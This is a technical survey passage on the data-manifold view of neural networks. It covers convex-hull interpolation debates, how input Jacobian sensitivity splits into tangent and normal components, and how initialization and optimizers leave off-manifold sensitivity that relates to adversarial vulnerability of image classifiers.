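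In Guo and colleagues' experiments, mixup cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.5% to 4.2% and on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%. It raised the error rate on MNIST from 0.52% to 0.57% and on reduced-size ImageNet photographs from 53.0% to 54.9%. They attribute much of the harm to intrusion, which is plausible for digits. But a blend of two photographs seldom looks like a real photograph of something else, so the ImageNet result probably has another cause. Their variant of mixup trains a second network to distinguish blends from real images and avoids blends that this network cannot distinguish. The variant had a lower error rate than both ordinary training and mixup on all eight datasets. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes the simpler remedy of blending only examples that are close together.

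### Do test images lie between training images?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that test images almost never lie between training images. If they are right, measurements on blends are less relevant to ordinary performance than they would otherwise be. They count a test point as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, meaning that it is a weighted average of training points with no negative weights, and as extrapolation otherwise.

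Suppose N points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. A theorem shows that, as d grows, a new point drawn the same way almost certainly falls outside their convex hull if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and inside it if N is above. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

This problem can arise even when the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be far larger than the dimension of the manifold itself. Balestriero and colleagues also tested the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. With 10 randomly chosen features out of 512, 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero.

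A test image can lie outside the convex hull of the training set and still be fairly close to it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull in pixel space. But the most distant CIFAR-10 image was only about a quarter of the hull's diameter away, and random points would be much further. He concludes that classifiers have to extrapolate, though only moderately.

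Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that a hull of straight lines is the wrong test for curved data. In the bright-pixel example, place 5 is between places 0 and 10, but the image with the pixel at place 5 is not a weighted average of the images with it at 0 and 10. He compressed the 128 activations of a classifier's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few numbers. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and almost all test images lay inside the training hull in that compressed space.

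That result depends partly on the compression. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with each of eight standard methods. Every method put some corners inside the hull. Whether a point counts as interpolation therefore depends on the coordinates, and much of the disagreement is about which ones to use.

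Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that distance to the nearest training image predicted accuracy better and more consistently than hull membership did. He could compare the two because, with 16 numbers per image, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to generalization.

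*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides points outside the convex hull into two kinds. Some are still combinations of training points if negative weights are allowed, as on Novak and colleagues' ellipses. The paper reserves "extrapolation" for this case and calls anything beyond it "hyperpolation". An MNIST test image with ink in a pixel that is blank in every training image requires hyperpolation. The training images contain no information about how the output should depend on that pixel.

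## How does sensitivity at a data point divide between directions along the data and directions leaving it?

To separate the tangent and normal contributions to the Jacobian norm at a data point, let P_T be the matrix that projects any input change onto the tangent directions at that point, and let P_N be the matrix that projects it onto the normal directions. Every change is the sum of its two projections, so

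J = J P_T + J P_N

‖J‖² = ‖J P_T‖² + ‖J P_N‖².

The second line is Pythagoras' theorem applied to each row of J. Each row is the gradient of one output, and its tangent and normal parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the row's squared length.

For example, a network with one output might have gradient (4, 3) at the point (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1. The circle runs vertically at this point, so the tangent part of the gradient is (0, 3) and the normal part is (4, 0). Their squared norms are 9 and 16, which add up to 25, so the tangent share is 9/25, or 36%. Some papers report the ratio without squaring, which is 3/5 for the tangent part and 4/5 for the normal part, so the two ratios don't add up to 1.

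### The chance baseline

A tangent share is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the input directions are tangent. Suppose an MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and the data manifold has 14 dimensions. If the Jacobian were randomly oriented, each direction would have the same expected share of its squared norm, so the tangent directions would together hold 14/784, or about 1.8%. If the share is measured with norms instead of squared norms, this baseline is about 0.13.

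If the measured tangent share of the squared norm were 10%, the normal directions together would hold nine times as much as the tangent directions. But each tangent direction would hold 0.71% on average, and each normal direction only 0.12%. The network's squared sensitivity would therefore be about six times as large per tangent direction as per normal direction, which corresponds to a slope about 2.5 times as steep.

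The per-direction figure gives the typical response to a random step of fixed length along the manifold or away from it. An adversarial perturbation can instead follow the steepest direction. For a single output, the steepest normal slope equals the length of the gradient's normal part. If the gradient has length 1 and the tangent part accounts for 10% of its squared length, the steepest normal slope is 0.95 and the steepest tangent slope is 0.32.

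### Estimating the tangent directions

There is no formula for the tangent directions at a real photograph, so researchers have to estimate them. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) fit a flat surface through a data point's nearest neighbours in the training set by finding the neighbours' leading principal components. This works if the neighbours are small deformations of the image. On a circle of radius 1, a neighbour 0.1 radians away is displaced by 0.0998 in the tangent direction and 0.005 in the normal direction. At 1 radian the displacements are 0.84 and 0.46, so a surface fitted to such distant neighbours mixes tangent and normal directions.

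Anders and colleagues used this method on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, but found CIFAR-10 too sparsely sampled for it, because a photograph's nearest neighbours were entirely different pictures. Even on MNIST, they had to judge how many dimensions to use, and they chose 30 because that many directions reconstructed the images well. If the manifold has 7 to 13 dimensions, as Pope and colleagues estimated, more than half of those 30 directions are normal to it.

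For CIFAR-10, a trained autoencoder provides estimates of the directions tangent to the data manifold. Its decoder turns a latent code into an image, so the decoder's Jacobian describes how the image changes as each number in the code changes. The leading singular vectors of that Jacobian approximate the tangent directions. They are exact if the autoencoder reproduces every image perfectly and the decoder produces only images on the manifold. Otherwise, they are tangent to the surface formed by the decoder's outputs, which may differ from the data manifold.

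Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that the best image generators of the time needed codes with nearly as many numbers as the image has pixels. With such a code, almost every direction counts as tangent, so even a random gradient has a tangent share near 100%.

They avoided having to estimate the tangent directions by generating the data themselves. They trained an autoencoder with a ten-number code on MNIST, used its decoder to produce a new set of digits, and trained a classifier on those. The tangent directions are known exactly for these digits, but the digits vary in only ten ways and have no sensor noise, so the results may not carry over to real images.

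Errors in the tangent estimate can make the measured share of sensitivity along the data too high or too low. Including unrelated directions moves the share towards the baseline. Estimates from nearest neighbours tend to include normal directions in which the data vary a lot, which makes the share too high if the network is sensitive to those directions.

### Measured tangent shares

Bordt and colleagues generated digits with 1,024 pixels that lie on a ten-dimensional manifold, so a random vector would have about 1% of its squared norm in the tangent space, or a tangent component about 0.1 times its full length. They measured the gradient of the predicted class's logit in a convolutional network with over 99% test accuracy. On average, the gradient's tangent component was 0.31 times its full length, which corresponds to about 10% of the squared norm. The other 90% was normal to the manifold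 but spread over 1,014 directions, so the average tangent direction held about 11 times as much as the average normal direction. Softmax saturation doesn't affect this result, because the logit is computed before the softmax.

Alignment was weaker on CIFAR-10, whose images were passed through an autoencoder with a 144-number code. On the images in one of the user studies, the ratio averaged 0.27, against a baseline of 0.22. Some of the difference from MNIST may come from a worse tangent estimate.

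During training, the ratio started at the chance level, rose quickly in the first steps, and then fell as the digit classifier fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images, prevented this fall and gave a final ratio of 0.68. Bordt and colleagues also trained on random labels, and concluded from the result that a network learns some properties of the manifold from the images alone.

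High accuracy does not guarantee that a network's gradient aligns with the data manifold. For every input dimension above 1, there provably exist a dataset and an infinitely wide two-layer network with zero test error whose gradient is tangent to the manifold at more than 49% of the data and normal to it at more than 49%.

The gradient of a linear classifier in the plane can be tangent or normal to the data, depending on how the classes are arranged. If all the data lie on one horizontal line, with negative examples on the left and positive ones on the right, the gradient runs along the line. If the negative examples lie on one horizontal line and the positive examples on another above it, the classifier has to separate them by height, and its gradient is normal to both lines. Image data resemble the second case if each class has its own surface, as Brown and colleagues proposed, so an image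 classifier may need some normal sensitivity to tell the classes apart.

### Why outputs on the manifold don't fix the normal part

The function f(x) = x₂ has the gradient (0, 1) at the point (1, 0) on the unit circle, which is tangent to the circle. Adding 5(r² − 1), where r is the distance from the origin, leaves the function's values on the circle unchanged but changes the gradient at (1, 0) to (10, 1). The tangent share of the squared gradient length drops from 100% to about 1%.

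The same construction works on any manifold. A function that is zero everywhere on the manifold has no slope along it, so its gradient at a data point is normal to the manifold. Adding such a function to a network changes the network's slopes in the normal directions but not its outputs on the manifold.

Anders and colleagues prove the general form. Let S be a smooth d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional input space, and let f be any smooth function on S. For any choice of the D − d normal derivatives at each point of S that varies smoothly over S, there is a smooth function F on the whole input space that equals f on S and has those normal derivatives.

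The proof starts near a single point, with curved coordinates in which S is the set where the last D − d coordinates are zero. There we can write

F(x) = f(x₁, …, x_d) + Σᵢ vᵢ(x₁, …, x_d) xᵢ,

where i runs from d + 1 to D and vᵢ is the chosen derivative. The sum vanishes on S, and its derivative with respect to xᵢ there is vᵢ. Smooth weights that add up to 1 then blend these local functions into one. The slopes of the weights cancel on S, because all the local functions agree there.

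The theorem concerns smooth functions in general, which a given network architecture might not be able to represent. In practice, networks still have considerable freedom to vary their gradients in directions leaving the data. Anders and colleagues trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies of 92.5% and 91.8% whose input gradients looked very different. The gradients looked similar after projection onto the estimated tangent directions.

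In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to Jacobians averaged over a language model's internal activations. They stress that the normal part of a trained network is still not arbitrary, because the architecture and training also shape it.

The theorem also assumes an infinitely thin manifold, but real data have some thickness. If noise moves points off the circle by about 0.01, the term 5(r² − 1) changes their outputs by about 0.1. Noisy training data therefore limit the normal slopes, but only in directions where there is noise, and only weakly if the noise is small.

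### Alignment with high-variance directions

Some papers report that the Jacobian aligns with "the manifold" when they mean a flat subspace. In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Their Jacobian contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to a hidden layer's activations, and their manifold is the subspace spanned by the leading principal components of those activations.

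Over 100 epochs, relatively few components came to account for a significant fraction of the Jacobian's variance. The chance level is again the number of components divided by the number of dimensions. For 512 components, it is 3.1% in the first layer, which has 16,384 activations, and 12.5% in the third, which has 4,096. Kang and colleagues attribute the alignment to gradient descent, which builds the learned part of a layer's weights from the layer's input activations.

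The alignment was incomplete, since capturing a given fraction of the Jacobian's variance took substantially more components than capturing the same fraction of the activations' variance. One reason is that the weights reflect activations from all of training, while the components come only from current activations. Another is that later layers can amplify a component along which the activations vary little.

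A second experiment gives indirect evidence of how much lies outside the subspace. Kang and colleagues estimated gradients by adding noise to the hidden activations and correlating it with the change in the output. Let n be the number of activations, d the number of components, k the number of noise samples, and α the fraction of the squared gradient inside the subspace. The expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

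k/(k + n + 1) for noise in all directions, and

αk/(k + d + 1) for noise confined to the subspace.

Suppose n is 16,384, d is 512 and α is 0.5. With 1,000 samples, the values are 0.06 for unrestricted noise and 0.33 for confined noise. With 100,000 samples, unrestricted noise reaches 0.86 but confined noise only 0.50, because it misses the half of the gradient outside the subspace. In the CIFAR-10 network, confined noise gave better estimates early in training, especially in the lower layers. Unrestricted noise sometimes matched or slightly outperformed it later, as we would expect if part of the gradient lies outside the subspace.

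### Averaging over a dataset

The matrix JᵀJ gives the sensitivity in every direction, since vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖² for any direction v. Its trace is the squared Jacobian norm. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) averages this matrix over a dataset and splits the result into a gain, which measures total sensitivity, and a shape, which gives each direction's share of that total.

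They used the averaged matrices to match corresponding layers in independently trained CIFAR-10 networks, choosing among eight layers. With 768 principal directions of the images, they found the right layer 93.8% of the time using the full matrix and 78.1% using its shape alone. With 768 random directions, the figures were 85.1% and 55.7%. Absolute size therefore contains information that shares leave out.

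The averaged sensitivity can be highly concentrated in a few directions. *JLD* (2026) computes it for an image encoder, a network that turns images into feature vectors, with respect to the internal vectors that represent patches of the image. The paper finds that 64 directions account for 76.5% of the trace. The degree of concentration depends on the training method, however. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares the Jacobians of four encoders at individual inputs. CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE are sensitive mainly to a few directions, while an encoder trained with Barlow Twins is about equally sensitive to many.

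Concentrated sensitivity could still be tangent or normal to the data, and a matrix averaged over data points may not distinguish the two. On the unit circle, the function r = ‖x‖ has a purely normal gradient of length 1, while the two-output function x/r has a purely tangent Jacobian of norm 1. Averaging JᵀJ around the circle, where J is the Jacobian, gives the same matrix for both functions, with ½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the tangent and normal directions each rotate through every direction. Sensitivity therefore has to be split into tangent and normal parts at each data point before averaging.

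### A manifold defined by the network

Grementieri and Fioresi (2022), in *Model-Centric Data Manifold*, use the network itself to define a manifold. Their starting point is a version of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly a probability distribution changes. The usual matrix in deep learning describes changes to the weights, while theirs describes changes to the input:

G(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ,

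where pᵢ is the probability of class i and the gradients are with respect to the input x. For a small step δ, the change in the predicted distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is proportional to δᵀG(x)δ.

With C classes, the rank of G is at most C − 1. The gradients ∇log pᵢ are linearly dependent because the probabilities always add up to 1, so Σᵢ pᵢ∇log pᵢ = Σᵢ ∇pᵢ = 0. For MNIST, at most 9 of the 784 dimensions therefore affect the prediction to first order.

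Grementieri and Fioresi prove that, for a ReLU network, these few directions are tangent to a surface through x if G has constant rank. Inside a linear region, where the logit gradients are constant, the surface is a flat patch parallel to them. In their MNIST experiments, paths along one such surface connected valid digits, and moving perpendicular to it added noise to the images.

The Jacobian of the probabilities lies entirely within this surface's tangent space only because the gradients define that space, so the result doesn't show alignment with the data manifold. For CIFAR-10, the surface and the data manifold cannot coincide, because the surface has at most 9 dimensions and Pope and colleagues estimated 13 to 26 for the data. At least four of the data manifold's tangent directions at a typical photograph would then have no first-order effect on the prediction. The paper also notes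 that the MNIST surface includes ambiguous images between digits, to which the network gives a low probability for every class.

Saturation is also a practical problem, because G shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. This follows from its form in terms of the logits, G = J(z)ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J(z). Grementieri and Fioresi report that the constant-rank assumption holds for networks that are not fully trained.

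### How the Jacobian can be both aligned and mostly normal

The claims that the Jacobian lies mostly in the manifold and that normal gradients are large seem to conflict largely because "manifold" refers to two different sets of directions. In MNIST, the 86-dimensional subspace that holds 90% of the variance contains mostly normal directions. The table divides the squared norm of an invented Jacobian, assuming the manifold has 13 dimensions and its tangent directions lie inside this subspace.

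| Directions | Number | Share of squared norm | Share per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 13 | 20% | 1.54% |
| Normal, inside the 86-dimensional subspace | 73 | 60% | 0.82% |
| Normal, outside the subspace | 698 | 20% | 0.03% |

This Jacobian has 80% of its squared norm in the high-variance subspace, yet 80% is also normal to the data manifold, which leaves only 20% tangent to it. Kang and colleagues' result concerns the share in the high-variance subspace, while Bordt and colleagues report the tangent share.

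The tangent share also doesn't measure absolute sensitivity. Suppose training raises the squared Jacobian norm from 1 to 100 and the tangent share from 1.8% to 20%. Alignment has improved elevenfold, but the squared norm of the normal part has grown from 0.98 to 80. Khromov and Singh found that logit sensitivity at training points grows during training, so better alignment need not make a network less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold.

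Alignment is not always above chance. In the language models that Mackey and colleagues studied, the tangent and normal parts of the Jacobian at individual activations were roughly proportional to their numbers of directions, as expected by chance.

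## Why does training leave off-manifold directions close to their initial values?

An untrained network's sensitivity is spread randomly over all input directions. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would affect the output on some training example. If the data never vary in a direction, the network's random initial response to that direction can therefore remain after training.

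A linear model with two inputs shows this. Let f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that all data lie on the horizontal axis, so x₂ = 0, and that the target is 2x₁. The error on an example is (w₁ − 2)x₁, and the derivatives of half its square are

∂/∂w₁ = (w₁ − 2)x₁²

∂/∂w₂ = (w₁ − 2)x₁x₂ = 0.

From initial weights (0.3, 0.8), gradient descent ends at (2, 0.8). The second weight is the model's slope in the normal direction, and training does not change it. The initialization alone sets the size of a slope that the data leave unconstrained, so such a slope need not be large. In this example it is smaller than the tangent slope.

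### Two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, whose principal-component counts for MNIST appeared earlier, prove how much normal sensitivity remains in a network with one hidden layer. The network is

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

where x is an input of d numbers, σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU function, and i runs over the m hidden units. The vector wᵢ holds the weights into unit i, and uᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output. The entries of wᵢ start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. Each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed. The label y is 1 or −1, and the loss on an example is L(yN(x)), with L(q) = ln(1 + e^−q). All data lie in a flat subspace with codimension ℓ, so the ℓ normal directions are the same at every data point.

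The first step is to differentiate the loss on one example with respect to wᵢ, which gives

L′(yN(x)) · y · uᵢ · σ′(wᵢ · x) · x.

Everything before the final x is a single number, so every update to wᵢ is a sum of multiples of data points and lies in the data subspace. The part of wᵢ normal to that subspace, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

At any point x₀ in the data subspace, the gradient of the output is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k hidden units active there, so its normal part is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the same units.

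Which units are active does not depend on the vectors ŵᵢ, because x₀ has no normal part and the ŵᵢ did not affect training. The k terms of the sum are therefore still independent Gaussian vectors. Each entry of uᵢŵᵢ has variance 1/(md), so each of the ℓ entries of the sum has variance k/(md), and its expected squared length is kℓ/(md).

Finally, the squared length of a Gaussian vector with ℓ entries falls below half its expected value with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16). So with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length of the normal part of the gradient is at least

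√(kℓ/(2md)).

Suppose the inputs have 784 dimensions and the data fill a 32-dimensional subspace, so ℓ = 752. If half the hidden units are active, the bound is 0.49 and the typical length is 0.69. The probability that the length falls below the bound is less than 10⁻²⁰.

An untrained network with half its units active would have the same normal gradient. The theorem therefore shows that training fails to remove normal sensitivity, not that training creates it. This sensitivity is spread across the 752 directions, so the typical slope in each is only 0.025, compared with 0.69 along the normal gradient itself.

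### One direction that flips every prediction

A steep slope at a point might soon level off, so it does not guarantee that the prediction changes nearby. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that, with high probability, there is a single normal direction along which a step, forwards or backwards, flips the network's prediction at any given point of the data subspace. The required step length is at most proportional to the size of the output at that point, and this bound falls as normal directions make up more of the input space.

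This direction is the sum of the normal parts ŵᵢ of all units with a negative output weight, minus the sum of those of all units with a positive one. Independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a step in this direction changes each unit's input mainly through that unit's own ŵᵢ. The step raises the input to units with negative output weights and lowers the input to units with positive ones, which lowers the network's output.

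The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)ln(m²d). With 752 normal directions in 784 dimensions, that allows at most three hidden units. The constants are also loose. If one of the three units is active and has the sign needed to oppose the prediction, the guaranteed length is about 35 times the output, while an input whose entries are all 1 or −1 has length 28. The theorem is informative about how the length scales, but its bound is of little use for a network of ordinary size. Melamed and colleagues regard the requirement on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments use much wider networks.

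### Initialization scale and weight decay

If the leftover sensitivity comes from the initial weights, smaller initial weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues show that when the initial weights have standard deviation β, the normal gradient is, with high probability, at most β√(2kℓ/m), a bound that shrinks in proportion to β.

L2 regularization, which adds ½λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, makes gradient descent shrink even the weights that the data don't affect. At learning rate η, each step multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61% of the initial value remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000, so weak regularization can remove these weights only over a long training run.

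Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of the size of the initial weights in a three-layer network on two datasets: random points on a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and MNIST images reduced to their 32 leading principal components. They divided the first layer's initial weights by increasing factors, trained the network, and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction at each of 200 points. With smaller initial weights, changing the prediction took larger perturbations perpendicular to the data subspace, and also larger unrestricted ones. The size of the perturbation needed within the subspace stayed almost the same, as the theory predicts.

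They tested L2 regularization on toy data, including seven points on a line in the plane. After ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the points on either side of the line. With regularization or smaller initial weights, the boundary crossed the line almost at a right angle, so it was much farther from the points in the direction normal to the line. A five-layer network with every layer trained gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on fixing the output weights.

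### When later layers amplify the leftover weights

Fixing the output weights simplifies the theory, however. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows that, in a ReLU network of any depth, the normal part of the first layer's weights does not change during training. The later layers can still change how strongly the output responds to that part.

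The simplest case is a linear model with two layers, f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), on the same data as before. Suppose the overall slopes again start at (0.3, 0.8), with a² equal to b₁² + b₂². Training with very small steps leaves b₂ unchanged but increases a as the tangent slope ab₁ rises to 2, so the normal slope ab₂ rises from 0.8 to 1.34. If the tangent slope instead starts at 3 and falls to 2, the normal slope falls from 0.8 to 0.66.

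He and colleagues prove both effects for deep linear networks, under conditions on the starting weights. Networks usually start with small weights, and training has to increase their response to the data, which suggests that amplification is more common. The normal slope can therefore change a lot during training even when the first-layer weights are frozen.

### Directions with a little variance

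Real data vary at least slightly in most directions. For a linear model trained on squared error, the rate of learning in each direction depends on the variance v there. When the inputs have mean zero and vary independently along the chosen directions, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the corresponding weight by 1 − ηv, so after t steps a fraction

(1 − ηv)ᵗ

of the initial error remains. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, that fraction is 0.005% for a variance of 0.01, 37% for 0.001 and 90% for 0.0001. If the target does not depend on the direction, the error is the weight itself. Directions with variance well below 0.001 therefore keep most of their initial weight, while training largely erases it where the variance is well above 0.001.

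He and colleagues demonstrated the extreme case on an MNIST classifier with 98.14% test accuracy. They altered its first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least. The output for an image of a 2 changed only when they also moved the image in that direction. The variance in that direction was effectively zero, about 5 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than in the most variable direction. Pixels that are blank in every image would produce such directions, but most directions normal to the data manifold at an MNIST digit have far more variance.

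Fully learning a low-variance direction does not always make a network less sensitive to it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in a normal direction and N the number of training examples. He and colleagues show that the best-fitting linear model has a normal weight of at most about C/(σ√N), where C depends on the target and the data. The weight comes from chance correlations between the noise and the part of the target that a linear model cannot fit. With σ = 0.01, the bound is C for 10,000 examples and C/10 for a million. A network with small initial weights and too few examples may therefore be less sensitive in normal directions if training stops early.

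### Does the effect disappear with enough training?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the leftover weights matter only because training is finite. The logistic loss that Melamed and colleagues use never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after every example is classified correctly. In the limit, each weight vector points in the direction of a combination of data points, which has no normal component when the data fill a flat subspace. The leftover part does not shrink, but the rest of the weight vector keeps growing relative to it, so crossing the decision boundary in a normal direction takes an increasingly large step.

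Training approaches that limit very slowly. In a classifier with one weight w and training points at −1 and 1 with opposite labels, w grows like the logarithm of the number of steps once it is large, so going from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialization still matters in practice but deny that it is the main cause of vulnerability.

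In their own theory, the network learns its normal weights from the data. The data form several clusters in a D-dimensional input space, and each cluster varies in d dimensions. A different random shift moves each whole cluster, partly in directions along which no cluster varies internally. These shifts help identify the label, so a fully trained network uses them. An attacker can then imitate the shift of another class.

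The theorem bounds the size of the perturbation this requires. If the shifts have a fixed typical size per input, the bound on the perturbation's total length falls as the gap D − d grows. If the shifts have a fixed total length, that bound levels off. In both cases, the bound on the largest change to any single pixel falls towards zero, because the perturbation is spread over more pixels.

Two mechanisms can make a network sensitive in directions normal to the data manifold. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, the data contain no information about these directions, so the weights along them stay random. In Haldar and colleagues' setting, the data contain a little incidental information about them, and the network learns it. Smaller initial weights should help much less in the second case. In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, smaller initial weights or weight decay improved robustness only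 slightly.

Their image experiments fit both mechanisms. Adding a grey border to MNIST images leaves the distances between images unchanged but raises the input dimension, from 784 to 1,156 for a border three pixels wide. Convolutional networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. But the border is the same for every class, so it doesn't add the kind of shift between clusters that the theory relies on. Leftover random weights in the layers that process the border could explain the result at least as well.

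They also trained ResNet18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches at three resolutions. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while a nearest-neighbour estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to perturbations with the same limit per pixel.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also explains vulnerability through dimension, but it uses the dimension of the set of images a network assigns to a class. Across a range of published classifiers, random images were closest to this set when its dimension was high. Researchers still dispute how much of adversarial vulnerability any of these accounts explains.

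### Useful directions that training learns too slowly

A weight in a normal direction can also be harmful because it is too small. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that tells birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak distinguishes the rest, but it varies little. The paper calls high-variance features "on-manifold" and low-variance features "off-manifold", a looser distinction than the one between tangent and normal directions.

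Gradient descent has to use a step size small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the high-variance direction. A step size that small makes slow progress in the low-variance direction. In the paper's analysis of linear classifiers, the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance direction grows in proportion to (σ_on/σ_off)², where σ_on and σ_off are the standard deviations of the on-manifold and off-manifold features. If wing length has a standard deviation 100 times that of the beak feature, the beak weight takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as the wing weight.

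The loss can become small long before that, since wing length alone is enough to classify most cases. The classifier then classifies the training examples correctly, but its decision boundary passes close to some of them. The remedy is to train longer rather than stop early, or to use a method that takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flat.

Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST with and without KFAC, an optimizer that adapts its steps to an estimate of the curvature. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy on adversarially perturbed images kept rising over 1,000 epochs, and it rose faster with KFAC. With KFAC, about 80% of MNIST images were still classified correctly under perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, compared with 3.5% in earlier work on ordinary training. A CIFAR-10 network trained for 4,000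 epochs without KFAC reached about 60% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255.

These figures are surprisingly high for networks that never saw a perturbed image in training. They may be partly due to saturation, which shrinks the loss gradient that the attack follows, so the attack may fail even where a successful perturbation exists. Attacking the logits would be a better test. Networks with batch normalization did not become more robust with longer training, which the paper attributes to their tending toward different decision boundaries.

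### Why Adam behaves differently

The frozen-weights argument requires each update to be a sum of multiples of data points. Plain gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step, both satisfy this. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, which can give the update a component outside the data subspace.

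Sign descent, an extreme form of adaptive optimization, moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Suppose all data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1), and a linear model has to output 5 at the point (2, 1). From zero weights, gradient descent moves along (2, 1) and ends with weights (2, 1), which have no component perpendicular to the line. Sign descent moves along (1, 1) and ends at (1.67, 1.67), which also gives the correct output but has a perpendicular slope of magnitude 0.75. A small initialization cannot prevent this, because the perpendicular slope started at zero.

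The effect depends on how the data subspace is oriented relative to the individual input coordinates. If the data lie exactly on the first axis, the second weight always has zero gradient, so neither sign descent nor Adam changes it. First-layer weights attached to pixels that are blank in every image therefore keep their initial values under Adam too.

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) analyses a linear model with three inputs. It describes the inputs by their frequency components, which measure how quickly values change from one input to the next. The data have no variance in the highest frequency. Gradient descent left the weight for that frequency at its initial value of 0.02. The weight grew under sign descent, and Adam showed the same pattern. The sign-descent model's worst-case error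 was 1.146 times that of the gradient-descent model, which implies a final weight of about 4.3.

They also trained image classifiers on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and a related method called RMSProp. Test accuracy on unmodified images was similar for all three. The table gives the average accuracy on test images with random noise and two kinds of adversarial perturbation.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
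|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

Ma and colleagues also linked the difference to directions in which images vary little. They added noise in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band, where images vary most, hurt all the networks about equally. Noise in higher bands did little harm to the networks trained with SGD but considerably more to the other two, especially on CIFAR-100. Removing over half of the frequency components from the training images had hardly affected test accuracy, so ordinary training evidently does little to constrain how a network uses those components.

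### How much of the initialization survives

*Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) looks for directions in the space of all a network's parameters that training leaves unchanged. The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. In the linear model at the start of this section, training takes any initial weights (w₁, w₂) to (2, w₂). Changing the initial w₁ therefore has no effect on the final weights, while changing the initial w₂ changes the final w₂ by the same amount, so the training Jacobian has 0 and 1 on its diagonal.

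They computed this matrix for a network with 64 hidden units and 4,810 parameters, trained on 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. About 3,000 of its singular values were extremely close to 1, and training left perturbations of the initial parameters along the corresponding directions almost unchanged. Training magnified perturbations along roughly 500 other directions and shrank them along about 750.

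Belrose and Scherlis tested the surviving directions by changing the trained parameters along each one. This hardly changed predictions on test digits. On images of white noise, the same changes had about as much effect as changes along other directions, and they also had a clear effect on digits with inverted colours. Both kinds of image are far from the data, so the experiment shows that initial randomness affects the network's behaviour there, but it does not measure the slope in normal directions at a digit.

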